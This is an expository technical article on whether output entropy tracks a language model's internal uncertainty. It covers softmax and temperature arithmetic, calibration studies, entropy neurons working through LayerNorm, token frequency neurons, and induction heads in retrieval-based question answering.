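# Output entropy as a measure of a language model's internal uncertainty

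## What output entropy measures and what it is taken to show

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and a model's vocabulary usually contains many thousands. To generate text, the model draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The Shannon entropy of the distribution measures how spread out the probability is. At some steps nearly all of it falls on one token, and at others it spreads over dozens.

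Many researchers treat output entropy as a sign of how uncertain the model is. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) lists some of its uses, including detecting fabricated answers, stopping a chain of reasoning once further steps add nothing, and locating the steps at which a solution could branch. The formula for entropy does not guarantee that the spread of a distribution over tokens reflects anything else, such as the chance of a mistake or a gap in what the model has learned, but all of these uses assume that it does.

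### From hidden state to entropy

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token position the model carries a vector of activations from layer to layer, the hidden state (also called the residual stream). After the last layer and a normalisation step, the model multiplies the hidden state $h$ of the final position by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of raw scores, the logits:

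$$z = W_U h$$

Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u/T}}$$

Here $v$ is a token, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the person running the model chooses. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the distribution the model learned in training. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution by magnifying the differences between logits, and a higher one flattens it.

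Once a token $v$ has appeared, its surprise is $-\log p(v)$, which is large when the model had given that token little probability. Entropy is the surprise to expect on average, before any token has appeared:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

The unit of entropy is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The maximum is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 16.6 bits for 100,000 tokens.

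If a vocabulary has four tokens and all their logits are 0, each token has probability 1/4 and a surprise of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so the entropy is 4 × 1/4 × 2 = 2 bits. If the first logit rises to 4, the first token's probability becomes 54.6/57.6 = 0.948 and each of the others' becomes 1/57.6 = 0.0174, since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^0$ is 1. Their surprises are 0.077 and 5.85 bits, and the entropy is 0.948 × 0.077 + 3 × 0.0174 × 5.85, or about 0.38 bits. If one of the unlikely tokens appears, its surprise is 5.85 bits, far above the entropy at that step.

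Changing the temperature changes these figures but not the hidden state. The peaked distribution has an entropy of 1.32 bits at $T = 2$ and 0.013 bits at $T = 0.5$, so a reported entropy means little without the temperature. Outsiders also have difficulty measuring the entropy of commercial models. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, could obtain only the 20 most probable tokens at each step from OpenAI and DeepSeek. They combined the rest into a single "other" token, so their entropies are probably slightly too low.

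### What "uncertainty" can mean

By definition, output entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token. Much of this spread has little to do with doubt in the ordinary sense. For example, a model may divide its probability between "so" and "therefore" when both lead to the same conclusion. In *ARES*, a study of models that reason over text and images, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that high-entropy tokens often included punctuation and bits of formulas, whereas "but" and "however", which can mark a real turn in an argument, sometimes had very low entropy. Entropy averaged over windows of four to eight tokens identified the decisive moments in the reasoning better than the entropy of single tokens did.

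People who ask whether a model is uncertain usually mean uncertain about its answer. The relevant distribution is then over whole answers, with answers of the same meaning counted as one. Its entropy is called answer entropy, and semantic entropy is the best-known estimate of it. Token entropy can fall while the solution goes wrong. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters attempted problems from a mathematics competition, and token entropy declined at similar rates in their correct and incorrect solutions.

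Answer entropy does not show whether an answer is correct either. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6, and another step of reasoning changes these to 0.1 and 0.9. The entropy drops from 0.97 to 0.47 bits while the right answer becomes four times less likely. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that a fall in answer entropy does not by itself imply that the right answer has become more likely. They see "no *a priori* reason" for the two to go together, since entropy depends only on the model's own distribution, which may not match the world.

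Uncertainty can also mean lack of knowledge. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, and more or better data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real randomness or openness in the matter itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, for which no amount of training would allow a better forecast than 50%. In theory the two add up:

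$$H(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y \mid x, \theta)\big] + I(y;\theta)$$

The left side is the total entropy of the prediction $y$ for an input $x$, after averaging predictions over all the parameter settings $\theta$ that the training data leave plausible. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average entropy that remains once the parameters are fixed. The second is the epistemic part, which grows as the predictions of plausible settings diverge. In practice, a developer trains one model with one $\theta$, so they can't observe this divergence. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that the epistemic term has no tractable estimator at the scale of language models, and uses a variance-based approximation instead. An output entropy of 1 bit could come from a coin toss or from a historical date for which the training text left two plausible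 candidates.

Open questions do not reliably produce high entropy. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 to flip a coin, a question with 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty. The model answered "heads" every time, with an entropy of about 0.0002 bits. For a six-sided die, the theoretical value is 2.58 bits and the model's was 0.28. "Heads" is a valid reply, but the entropy would badly mislead anyone who used it to measure how open the question was.

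Finally, "uncertainty" can mean an internal state that later computation uses. Confidence is such a state in humans and animals, and low confidence leads them to gather more information or decline a test. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for an equivalent in language models, a quantity in the hidden states that helps determine whether the model answers or abstains. Output entropy might reflect such a state, or it might arise without one.

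Output entropy directly measures how widely probability is spread over tokens. It can serve as a measure of doubt about the answer, missing knowledge or an internal state only to the extent that experiments support that use.

### Testing the proxy against answers and against internals

One way to judge the proxy is to compare it with correctness on questions with known answers. For probabilities, the natural standard is calibration, which means that about 80% of the answers to which the model gives 80% should be correct. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by probability and averages the gaps between each bin's average probability and its accuracy. Entropy is not a probability of being right, so researchers more often judge it by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right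 one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Good calibration does not ensure a good AUROC. For example, a model that assigns 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5.

Temperature can change which of two distributions has the higher entropy. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o four-option factual questions and found that its probabilities had to be rescaled with a temperature of 4.1 to match its accuracy. The probability of the chosen option then separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. They treat AUROC as unaffected by this rescaling because it keeps confidence values in the same order. That is exactly true with two options, but not always with more. A distribution split evenly between two tokens has 1 bit of entropy at every temperature, whereas the entropy of the peaked distribution worked out above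 rises from 0.38 bits at $T = 1$ to 1.32 at $T = 2$.

Temperature can have a large effect on how well entropy performs as an uncertainty measure. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026) tested twelve open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on questions about images. On short answers, the highest token entropy in the response had an AUROC of 0.62 at the temperature of 0.1 that produced the answer, and 0.75 in a second pass at a temperature of 1. Part of the gain may come from sampling a new response, since a different token at any step changes every distribution after it.

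The other way to judge whether output entropy tracks internal uncertainty is to look inside the model, for example with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to read a property from hidden states. High accuracy shows that the property is decodable, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a hidden state can hold information that no later computation uses. Belinkov (2021) complained in *Probing Classifiers* that early work had largely assumed that models use such information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only for generating hypotheses, partly because hidden states have so many dimensions that spurious correlations are easy to find.

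Much of the evidence linking entropy to a model's internal states is correlational. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) uses linear regression to predict next-token entropy from the curvature of the path that hidden states trace across a text. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) compares models with people. In one Gemma model, a probe on the activations correlated at about 0.6 with the entropy of human responses, compared with 0.32 for the best measure computed from the logits. The gap suggests that the hidden states hold information about uncertainty that logit measures miss, though the probe, unlike the logit measures, had the advantage of being fitted to the human data.

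To show that an internal state causes a behaviour, researchers have to change the state, which is called an intervention. Kumaran and colleagues took Gemma 3 27B, an open model, and averaged its hidden states over two sets of 25 correctly answered questions, one answered with high confidence and the other with low confidence. They used the difference between the averages as a direction, which they added to or subtracted from the hidden state while the model answered 500 other questions with the option to abstain. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest shift towards high confidence. This is good evidence that something along that direction drives abstention. It is less clear that the direction represents only confidence. The researchers had ranked the questions by the margin between the best answer and the abstention option, so the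 direction may also represent a tendency to pick the abstention option.

The same study shows why evidence that a score predicts correctness and evidence about a model's internal states cannot replace each other. The AUROC of 0.90 came from GPT-4o, whose activations the researchers could not see. A score can separate right answers from wrong ones merely because hard questions share some feature, such as rare names, even if the model has no internal representation of doubt. In Gemma, the push towards confidence lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 53.7% on the questions the model answered, because it attempted some it would otherwise have declined. An internal state can therefore govern behaviour without reliably indicating whether an answer is correct. Interventions require access to a model's weights, so most of this evidence comes from open models of up to about 70 billion parameters and may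 not apply to the strongest current systems.

### Why the proxy looked good

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, asked whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were calibrated on question answering and reported "a relatively emphatic no". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic got a much more favourable result with larger models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested base models, which are trained only to predict text, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability that the model assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of tests, and calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

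The models' calibration depended a good deal on the multiple-choice format. When every option is a single letter, the distribution over next tokens is also the distribution over answers, so token uncertainty and answer uncertainty, which usually differ, are the same. Calibration was worse when the models had to write the options out. It was also worse when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the 52-billion-parameter model chose too rarely. The models could compare the options they were shown, which is easier than judging each one on its own.

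In the same paper, Kadavath and colleagues also tested entropy itself. They drew 200 answers to each question and estimated the entropy of the resulting distribution, treating every wording as a separate answer. On trivia, questions that the model got right had lower entropy on average. On programming problems, the measure became less useful as models grew, because larger models wrote many different working programs. They concluded that this entropy was "not a robust measure" of whether a model knows the answer. They also found that post-training with human feedback worsened calibration, though setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this.

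Later work has narrowed the claim further. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tracked sixteen open models of 1.5 to 34 billion parameters as they reasoned, and correlated the entropy of their answers with the surprisal of the right answer, which rises as the model gives that answer less probability. A positive correlation means that entropy tends to fall as the right answer becomes more likely. On school arithmetic problems, the correlation was −0.32 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.76 for the instruction-tuned version. For a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.80 on the same problems but −0.77 on competition mathematics, where the model's answers converged as the right one became less likely. These figures are compatible with the 2022 calibration result, which compared different questions rather than steps within one solution. But a drop in entropy partway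 through a solution indicates progress toward the right answer only for some models on some problems.

Results from tests on finished text are similarly mixed. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that entropy rises sharply where reasoning errors begin. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), however, the entropies of working and failing programs overlap heavily, and many of the failures are confident errors with low output entropy. Results also depend on answer length. In tests by Seifi and colleagues, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.75 on short answers but only 0.57 on long ones, where the correctness of the whole answer depends much less on any single token.

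## How a model's last layer sets its output entropy

A transformer normalises the hidden state between the last layer and the unembedding. This lets a few units in the last layer raise or lower the output entropy without changing the most likely token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues traced how this works in open models of up to 7 billion parameters (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024).

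### Shrinking every logit at once

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits of 4, 2 and 0. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the entropy is about 0.44 nats. Halving the logits to 2, 1 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and an entropy of about 0.83 nats. The entropy has nearly doubled, but the ranking of the tokens has not changed, so always choosing the most probable token would produce the same text. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 also halves the logits, and a model can produce the same effect internally through the normalisation step.

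In GPT-2 this step is layer normalisation, or LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state after the last layer, $m(x)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ are the mean and variance of its entries, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ rescale and shift each entry separately. The unembedding matrix then multiplies $\mathrm{LN}(x)$, which is the $h$ in the earlier formula $z = W_U h$. LLaMA models use a variant called RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean or add $\beta$.

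When the vector $x$ gets longer, the denominator grows, so everything $x$ already contained contributes less to every logit. Only the fixed contribution of $\beta$ is not divided, so in models with this shift the ranking of tokens can change slightly.

Suppose a component adds to $x$ a vector that the unembedding maps to almost nothing. The vector has almost no direct effect on the logits, but it lengthens $x$, which shrinks them all. If it is perpendicular to $x$ and $r$ times as long, the length of $x$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+r^2}$. A vector half as long as $x$ shrinks the logits by about 11%, and halving them requires a vector about 1.7 times as long as $x$. A component must therefore write large vectors to shrink the logits substantially in this way.

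### Entropy neurons

Each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron, a block of thousands of units called neurons. At each token position, neuron $i$ computes an activation $n_i$, and the block adds $n_i w_i$ to the hidden state, where $w_i$ is the neuron's vector of output weights. Katz and Belinkov noticed in 2023 that a few neurons in GPT-2's last layer have unusually large output weights but barely affect the logits directly. Gurnee and colleagues independently found the same neurons and named them entropy neurons, because raising their activations changed the output entropy more than raising other neurons' activations did.

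Their large weights were a puzzle. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, so large weights tend to survive only if they improve the model's predictions. To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues looked for large weights combined with a low value of this measure:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_i) = \mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{W_U w_i}{\lVert W_U\rVert\,\lVert w_i\rVert}\right)$$

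The product $W_U w_i$ lists how much the neuron adds to the logit of each token. The denominator removes differences in scale by dividing by the length of $w_i$ and of each token's row in $W_U$. A low variance means the neuron adds nearly the same amount to every logit. Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the same factor, $e^c$.

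If these neurons matter but hardly touch the logits directly, they may work through the LayerNorm denominator. Stolfo and colleagues tested this idea with mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average $\bar n_i$ over a set of texts:

$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar n_i - n_i)\,w_i$$

They measured the effect on the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the surprise of the token that actually came next. A neuron's total effect is the average absolute change in loss:

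$$\mathrm{TE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\mathcal{L}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x)) - \mathcal{L}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x^{-i}))\big|\Big]$$

For the direct effect, they made the same replacement but held the denominator at its value from before the ablation:

$$\mathrm{DE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\mathcal{L}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x)) - \mathcal{L}\left(W_U\left(\frac{x^{-i}-m(x^{-i})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon}}\odot\gamma+\beta\right)\right)\right|\right]$$

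The quantity $1 - \mathrm{DE}(i)/\mathrm{TE}(i)$ is the share of the neuron's effect that depends on the change of scale. Over 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect, in some cases many times larger.

### Directions that the unembedding ignores

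The unembedding of GPT-2 Small maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, so it could give every direction of the hidden state some influence. Stolfo and colleagues analyzed it with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular input directions and gives each a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches it. The singular values fall sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th direction. A hidden state can therefore move a long way along the last dozen directions with almost no direct effect on the logits. The researchers call this region an "effective null space" because the matrix maps its directions to nearly zero, whereas a true null space contains only directions mapped to exactly zero.

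They then computed the share of each neuron's output weights that lies in it:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\lVert V_0^{\top} w_i\rVert}{\lVert w_i\rVert}$$

The columns of $V_0$ are the $k$ directions with the smallest singular values. A neuron with $\rho_i = 1$ writes only into the effective null space. The value of $k$ was 12 for GPT-2 Small and 40, about 1% of the dimensions, for LLaMA2 7B. In both models, the neurons with the largest $\rho$ were the ones whose effect depended most on LayerNorm or its RMSNorm equivalent. About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect depended on this normalization. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating one group of last-layer neurons over 4,000 tokens changed the entropy considerably but rarely changed the most probable token.

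The share was also about 80% in Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. In those models, most of the neurons' effect must come about in some other way. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that training choices explain part of the difference. They compared two versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, identical except that one was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The version with dropout had smaller singular values, especially among the last ten or so. If dropout encourages entropy neurons to form, a model's reliance on them depends partly on a setting that developers choose for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

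### Why flattening a distribution can pay

Higher entropy helps a model when it would otherwise be confidently wrong. In the example with three tokens, halving the logits raises the surprise of the top token only from 0.14 to 0.41 nats, but lowers that of the bottom token from 4.14 to 2.41 nats, a much larger change that helps when the bottom token appears. Training minimises average surprise, so a model that is overconfident in certain contexts does better with flatter predictions there, even if it cannot identify the individual errors.

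Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern in one of the strongest entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small, neuron 2378 of the last layer. When they capped its activation at its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens that the model had predicted correctly and rose on those where it had been confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes", presumably to make "Mesotherapy", and the neuron's high activation there limited the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had similar effects.

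This helps explain why entropy and error are related on average. But the neuron also raised entropy on correct predictions, so an active entropy neuron does not necessarily mean the model has made an error. Stolfo and colleagues treat entropy as a rough proxy for confidence and say they lack a precise definition of confidence.

### Token frequency neurons

When the context gives a model little information about the next token, the model can rely on how common each token is overall. Stolfo and colleagues studied this in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, whose training text is public. They compared its output distribution with the token frequencies in that text using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence tended to be smaller when output entropy was high, so the model's less certain predictions were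 generally closer to the overall token frequencies.

They also found neurons that adjust this gap directly, which they named token frequency neurons. These neurons act along a direction $v$ in the space of logits, whose entry for each token $t$ is the logarithm of its frequency minus the average over the vocabulary:

$$v_t = \log p_{\text{freq}}(t) - m(\log p_{\text{freq}})$$

Adding $a$ times this direction to the logits multiplies each token's probability by its frequency to the power $a$, and the softmax then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This makes common tokens more likely if $a$ is positive and rare tokens more likely if $a$ is negative. Unlike shrinking all the logits by the same factor, it can change which token is most likely.

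Adding $a$ times each token's log frequency to its logit can raise or lower the entropy. Suppose three tokens have frequencies in the ratio 100:10:1, and $a$ is 0.5. If their original probabilities are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85, they become 0.30, 0.19 and 0.51, and the entropy rises from 0.52 to 1.02 nats. If the original probabilities are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they become 0.96, 0.04 and 0.01, and the entropy falls from 0.52 to 0.19 nats. Raising the entropy in the second case would require a negative $a$, which shifts probability away from common tokens.

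Something like the second case seems typical of the Pythia model. One of its token frequency neurons moved the output closer to the overall token frequencies and raised the entropy, even though its weights suppressed common tokens and promoted rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them moves its output towards the true frequencies.

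To confirm that the neurons act through $v$, they ablated them while restoring the logits' original component along $v$, much as they had frozen the LayerNorm denominator before. For some neurons in GPT-2 Small and a larger Pythia model, this direction accounted for about 60% of the effect. These neurons' influence on the gap was comparable to that of entropy neurons in the Pythia model but much smaller in GPT-2 Small.

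### Taking LayerNorm away

If entropy neurons work through the LayerNorm denominator, they should stop working when the denominator no longer varies. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models from four GPT-2 models, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, by replacing the denominator in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Replacing all the denominators at once ruined the models, so the researchers replaced them one at a time and trained the model a little further after each change. They also penalized hidden states whose spread differed from one token to the next. As a control, they gave copies of the original models the same amount of extra training with LayerNorm.

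The resulting models predicted text almost as well as before. On filtered test data, the loss of the largest was only 0.03 higher than the original's. They were also more confident. In GPT-2 Medium, average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the expected calibration error rose to 0.034 from about 0.019. (Baroni and colleagues print the original value as 0.0019, but their interval for it is 0.018 to 0.020.)

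The researchers then ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in each version of GPT-2 Medium, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. Ablating each neuron increased the loss in the original model but had no effect on it in the version without LayerNorm. This strongly supports the mechanism, though the arithmetic already made this result likely, since a neuron that writes only into the null space cannot affect the logits once the denominator is constant. The experiment also shows that the extra training did not give the neurons another way to affect the logits.

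The fall in entropy is harder to interpret because the same three neurons also had a much weaker effect in the control model, so the extra training alone had changed their role. Baroni and colleagues also think the overconfidence is too large to be explained by the loss of entropy neurons alone, and suggest that other parts of the network may work poorly when hidden states vary in size.

The largest model without LayerNorm also had very high loss on a few texts. Its average loss on the unfiltered test data was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, and three of 10,000 samples caused nearly all of the increase. Those samples contained characters absent from the text used for the extra training, and the loss on single tokens reached 5 million. LayerNorm gives every hidden state a similar length before the unembedding, which limits how large the logits can become. Without it, an unfamiliar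 input can produce enormous logits and an entropy close to zero.

### Entropy neurons before and after post-training

Instruction-tuned models tend to be more overconfident than the base models they come from. A change in entropy neurons might explain this, since it could sharpen every prediction at once. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for such a change in the Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B model families. In the last layer of each model, they selected the ten neurons with the lowest LogitVar from the quarter with the largest output weights.

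Between eight and ten of the ten entropy neurons were the same before and after post-training. The shared neurons also kept nearly the same weights. Their ratio of weight size to the logarithm of LogitVar differed by at most 0.0017 between a base model and its post-trained version, compared with an average ratio of 0.088 across all the entropy neurons. The researchers concluded that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

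The comparison rules out only a large change in what these neurons add to the hidden state when they are active. Post-training could still change how active they are by changing the input they receive from earlier layers. A neuron with the same output weights would flatten the distribution less if its activation were lower. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure activations on the same text in both versions of the model, or ablate the neurons in both and compare the change in entropy. Du and colleagues compared only weights, so entropy neurons might still transmit part of the change even though it does not originate in them.

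### Copying from earlier text

Repeated text shows most clearly what drives entropy neurons. Transformers pass information between token positions through attention heads, each of which computes how much weight to give every earlier position. Some heads, called induction heads, continue repetitions. If "Mr Smith" appeared earlier in the text and "Mr" has just appeared again, an induction head attends to "Smith" and raises that token's logit.

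Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token sequences and repeated each one immediately. Entropy and loss both fell sharply during the second copy, since the model could predict it by copying the first. But neuron 2378 also became much more active, which pushed entropy up. When the researchers capped its activation at the average from the first copy, output entropy in the second copy fell by up to a further 70%. In ordinary web text with repeated runs of six tokens, the same procedure lowered entropy by up to 20%.

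To check that induction heads cause this activity, they forced individual heads to attend only to the first token, as many heads do when they have nothing to copy. Disabling the strongest induction head in this way cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Disabling two more induction heads as well brought the activation close to its level in the first copy, but disabling other heads in the same layers had little effect.

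The neuron seems to respond to repetition itself rather than to the particular token repeated. Replacing the head's output with its average over repeated text, which removes information about specific tokens, lowered the activation only from about 9 to about 8. But the same average output did little to activate the neuron in the first copy of the text, so some other signal must also be necessary. For most of the entropy neurons, the influence of induction heads also appears to pass through intermediate components.

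Some of this activity makes entropy a better guide to the real chance of error. Another entropy neuron, 2870, fires strongly only on the first few tokens of a repetition. Copying is more likely to be wrong there. For example, a second "Mr" may introduce a different person. Neuron 2378 stays active as the repetition continues, when the next token is almost certain.

### Answers from retrieved documents

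Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search system has placed in its prompt. Good answers often copy from these documents. If copying activates entropy neurons, correct answers could look more uncertain than they should. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters.

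They first measured how active the induction heads were. An idle head tends to attend to one uninformative position, such as a punctuation mark. So for each answer, they computed the highest average attention that its tokens gave to any single position, and averaged this over the five strongest induction heads. A high value of this measure, called SinkRate, means that the heads are mostly idle. Answers with unsupported content had higher SinkRates in all four settings, with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.73.

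A series of ablations followed on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages:

- For correct answers with strong induction activity, ablating the five induction heads raised both entropy and loss more than ablating five random heads did.
- Ablating the induction heads also reduced the activity of entropy neurons in all three models tested, whereas ablating random heads left it almost unchanged.
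- Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered output entropy consistently. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect.

Together, these results extend the GPT-2 Small finding to question answering. Induction heads lower entropy by supporting the right answer, but they also activate entropy neurons that raise it. Entropy rose when the first ablation removed the heads, so their overall effect is to lower it, and the entropy neurons cancel only part of that reduction.

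To examine whether this distorts entropy as a warning of errors, Kuleshova and colleagues built a corrected score, INTRYGUE, which multiplies the SinkRate by the output entropy. When the induction heads are active, the SinkRate is low and the score falls. One version of the score multiplies the averages over heads and tokens, and the other multiplies the lowest SinkRate by the highest token entropy. The table compares AUROCs for detecting unsupported or wrong answers in five models. For CoQA, it shows the first version next to average entropy. For XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, it shows the second next to maximum entropy.

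| Model | CoQA, entropy alone | CoQA, INTRYGUE | XSum, entropy alone | XSum, INTRYGUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

On CoQA, the correction changed the results by much less than the variation between runs. This matters because the researchers also ran their ablations on CoQA. They point out that its short answers, many of them "yes" or "no", often require reasoning rather than copying. Gains were larger on longer texts. On questions answered from web passages, the AUROC for Llama-2-13B rose from 0.62 with maximum entropy to 0.73 with INTRYGUE.

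Even there, the improvement does not show that the correction removed a distortion. The SinkRate predicts unsupported answers by itself, so multiplying it by entropy could help just by adding information. A more direct test would be to ablate the entropy neurons and see whether the remaining entropy separates good answers from bad ones more clearly. The distortion would be real only if the neurons added more entropy to correct answers than to incorrect ones. The ablations of induction heads covered only answers with strong induction activity, so they cannot show whether this happens.

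Results on CoQA also fit the idea of false alarms. For some answers, maximum entropy indicated an error while the SinkRate indicated a supported answer. For Qwen3-8B, entropy was right in only 8.1% of these cases. This may partly reflect how rare errors were among such answers, but it does show that high entropy is a poor warning when the model is copying from its source. The reverse error is also possible, because INTRYGUE measures support from the retrieved documents rather than truth, so a model that copies a false statement from one of them will receive a low score.

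### One entropy value, several causes

In the three-token example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 gave an entropy of 0.83 nats. These logits could come from a hidden state that only weakly favours the first token, or from one that favours it strongly, with an entropy neuron halving logits that would otherwise be 4, 2 and 0. Both cases give identical probabilities, so nobody could tell them apart from the output alone. The difference lies in the null space, a part of the hidden state that the unembedding discards. A pull towards or away from common words, or partial support for copying, could also produce the same entropy.

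Finding out why entropy is high therefore requires looking at activations. The cause may matter less for predicting how often the model will be wrong, if training has adjusted all of these influences to match the real error rate. But training does this only on average over the training text, so GPT-2's correction for repetition may suit web pages better than answers copied from a reliable document.

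Evidence for the full mechanism, including the comparison of total and direct effects, comes from models with at most 7 billion parameters. Among those released after LLaMA2, the mechanism held well in Phi-2 but only partly in Gemma 2B. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, Du and colleagues found neurons with the expected weights but did not ablate them. Kuleshova and colleagues evaluated Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Their ablations confirm that entropy neurons affect entropy in the three models tested, but an ordinary ablation cannot measure how much of the effect passes through normalisation.

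## How much of the hidden state the output distribution keeps

A language model computes its logits from the last hidden state, and the logits determine the output entropy. Neither step brings in information from elsewhere. The logits therefore can't reveal anything about the computation that is missing from the hidden state, and entropy can't reveal anything that is missing from the logits. For any property $Y$, such as whether an image in the prompt is blurred:

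$$I(Y;H) \le I(Y;z) \le I(Y;h)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state that enters the unembedding, $z$ the logits and $H$ the entropy. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another on average. Since $z$ is computed from $h$, and $H$ from $z$, the data-processing inequality gives $I(Y;h) \ge I(Y;z) \ge I(Y;H)$ for any quantity $Y$. It doesn't give the size of the gaps, but the step from $z$ to $H$ loses far more information than the step from $h$ to $z$.

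### Where the information goes

GPT-2 Small's unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Each logit gives one linear equation in 768 unknowns, so anyone with the matrix and all the logits could in principle solve for the hidden state. The softmax discards only one number, a constant added to all the logits. In practice, rounding errors would hide the part of the hidden state in the unembedding's effective null space, where entropy neurons mostly write.

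Entropy reduces the 50,257 probabilities to a single number. It doesn't depend on which tokens have the probability, so an even split between "yes" and "no" has the same entropy, 1 bit, as an even split between "Paris" and "Lyon". Distributions with very different shapes can also have the same entropy. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, and so does a distribution that gives one token a probability of 0.8 and divides the remaining 0.2 evenly among 84 others. If the probabilities are accurate, a top token from the first distribution is right 25% of the time and one from the second 80% of the time.

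The inequality limits what the best possible method could extract. A simple classifier, such as a linear probe, may still do better with entropy than with the hidden state, because entropy is a nonlinear function that it cannot compute from the hidden state.

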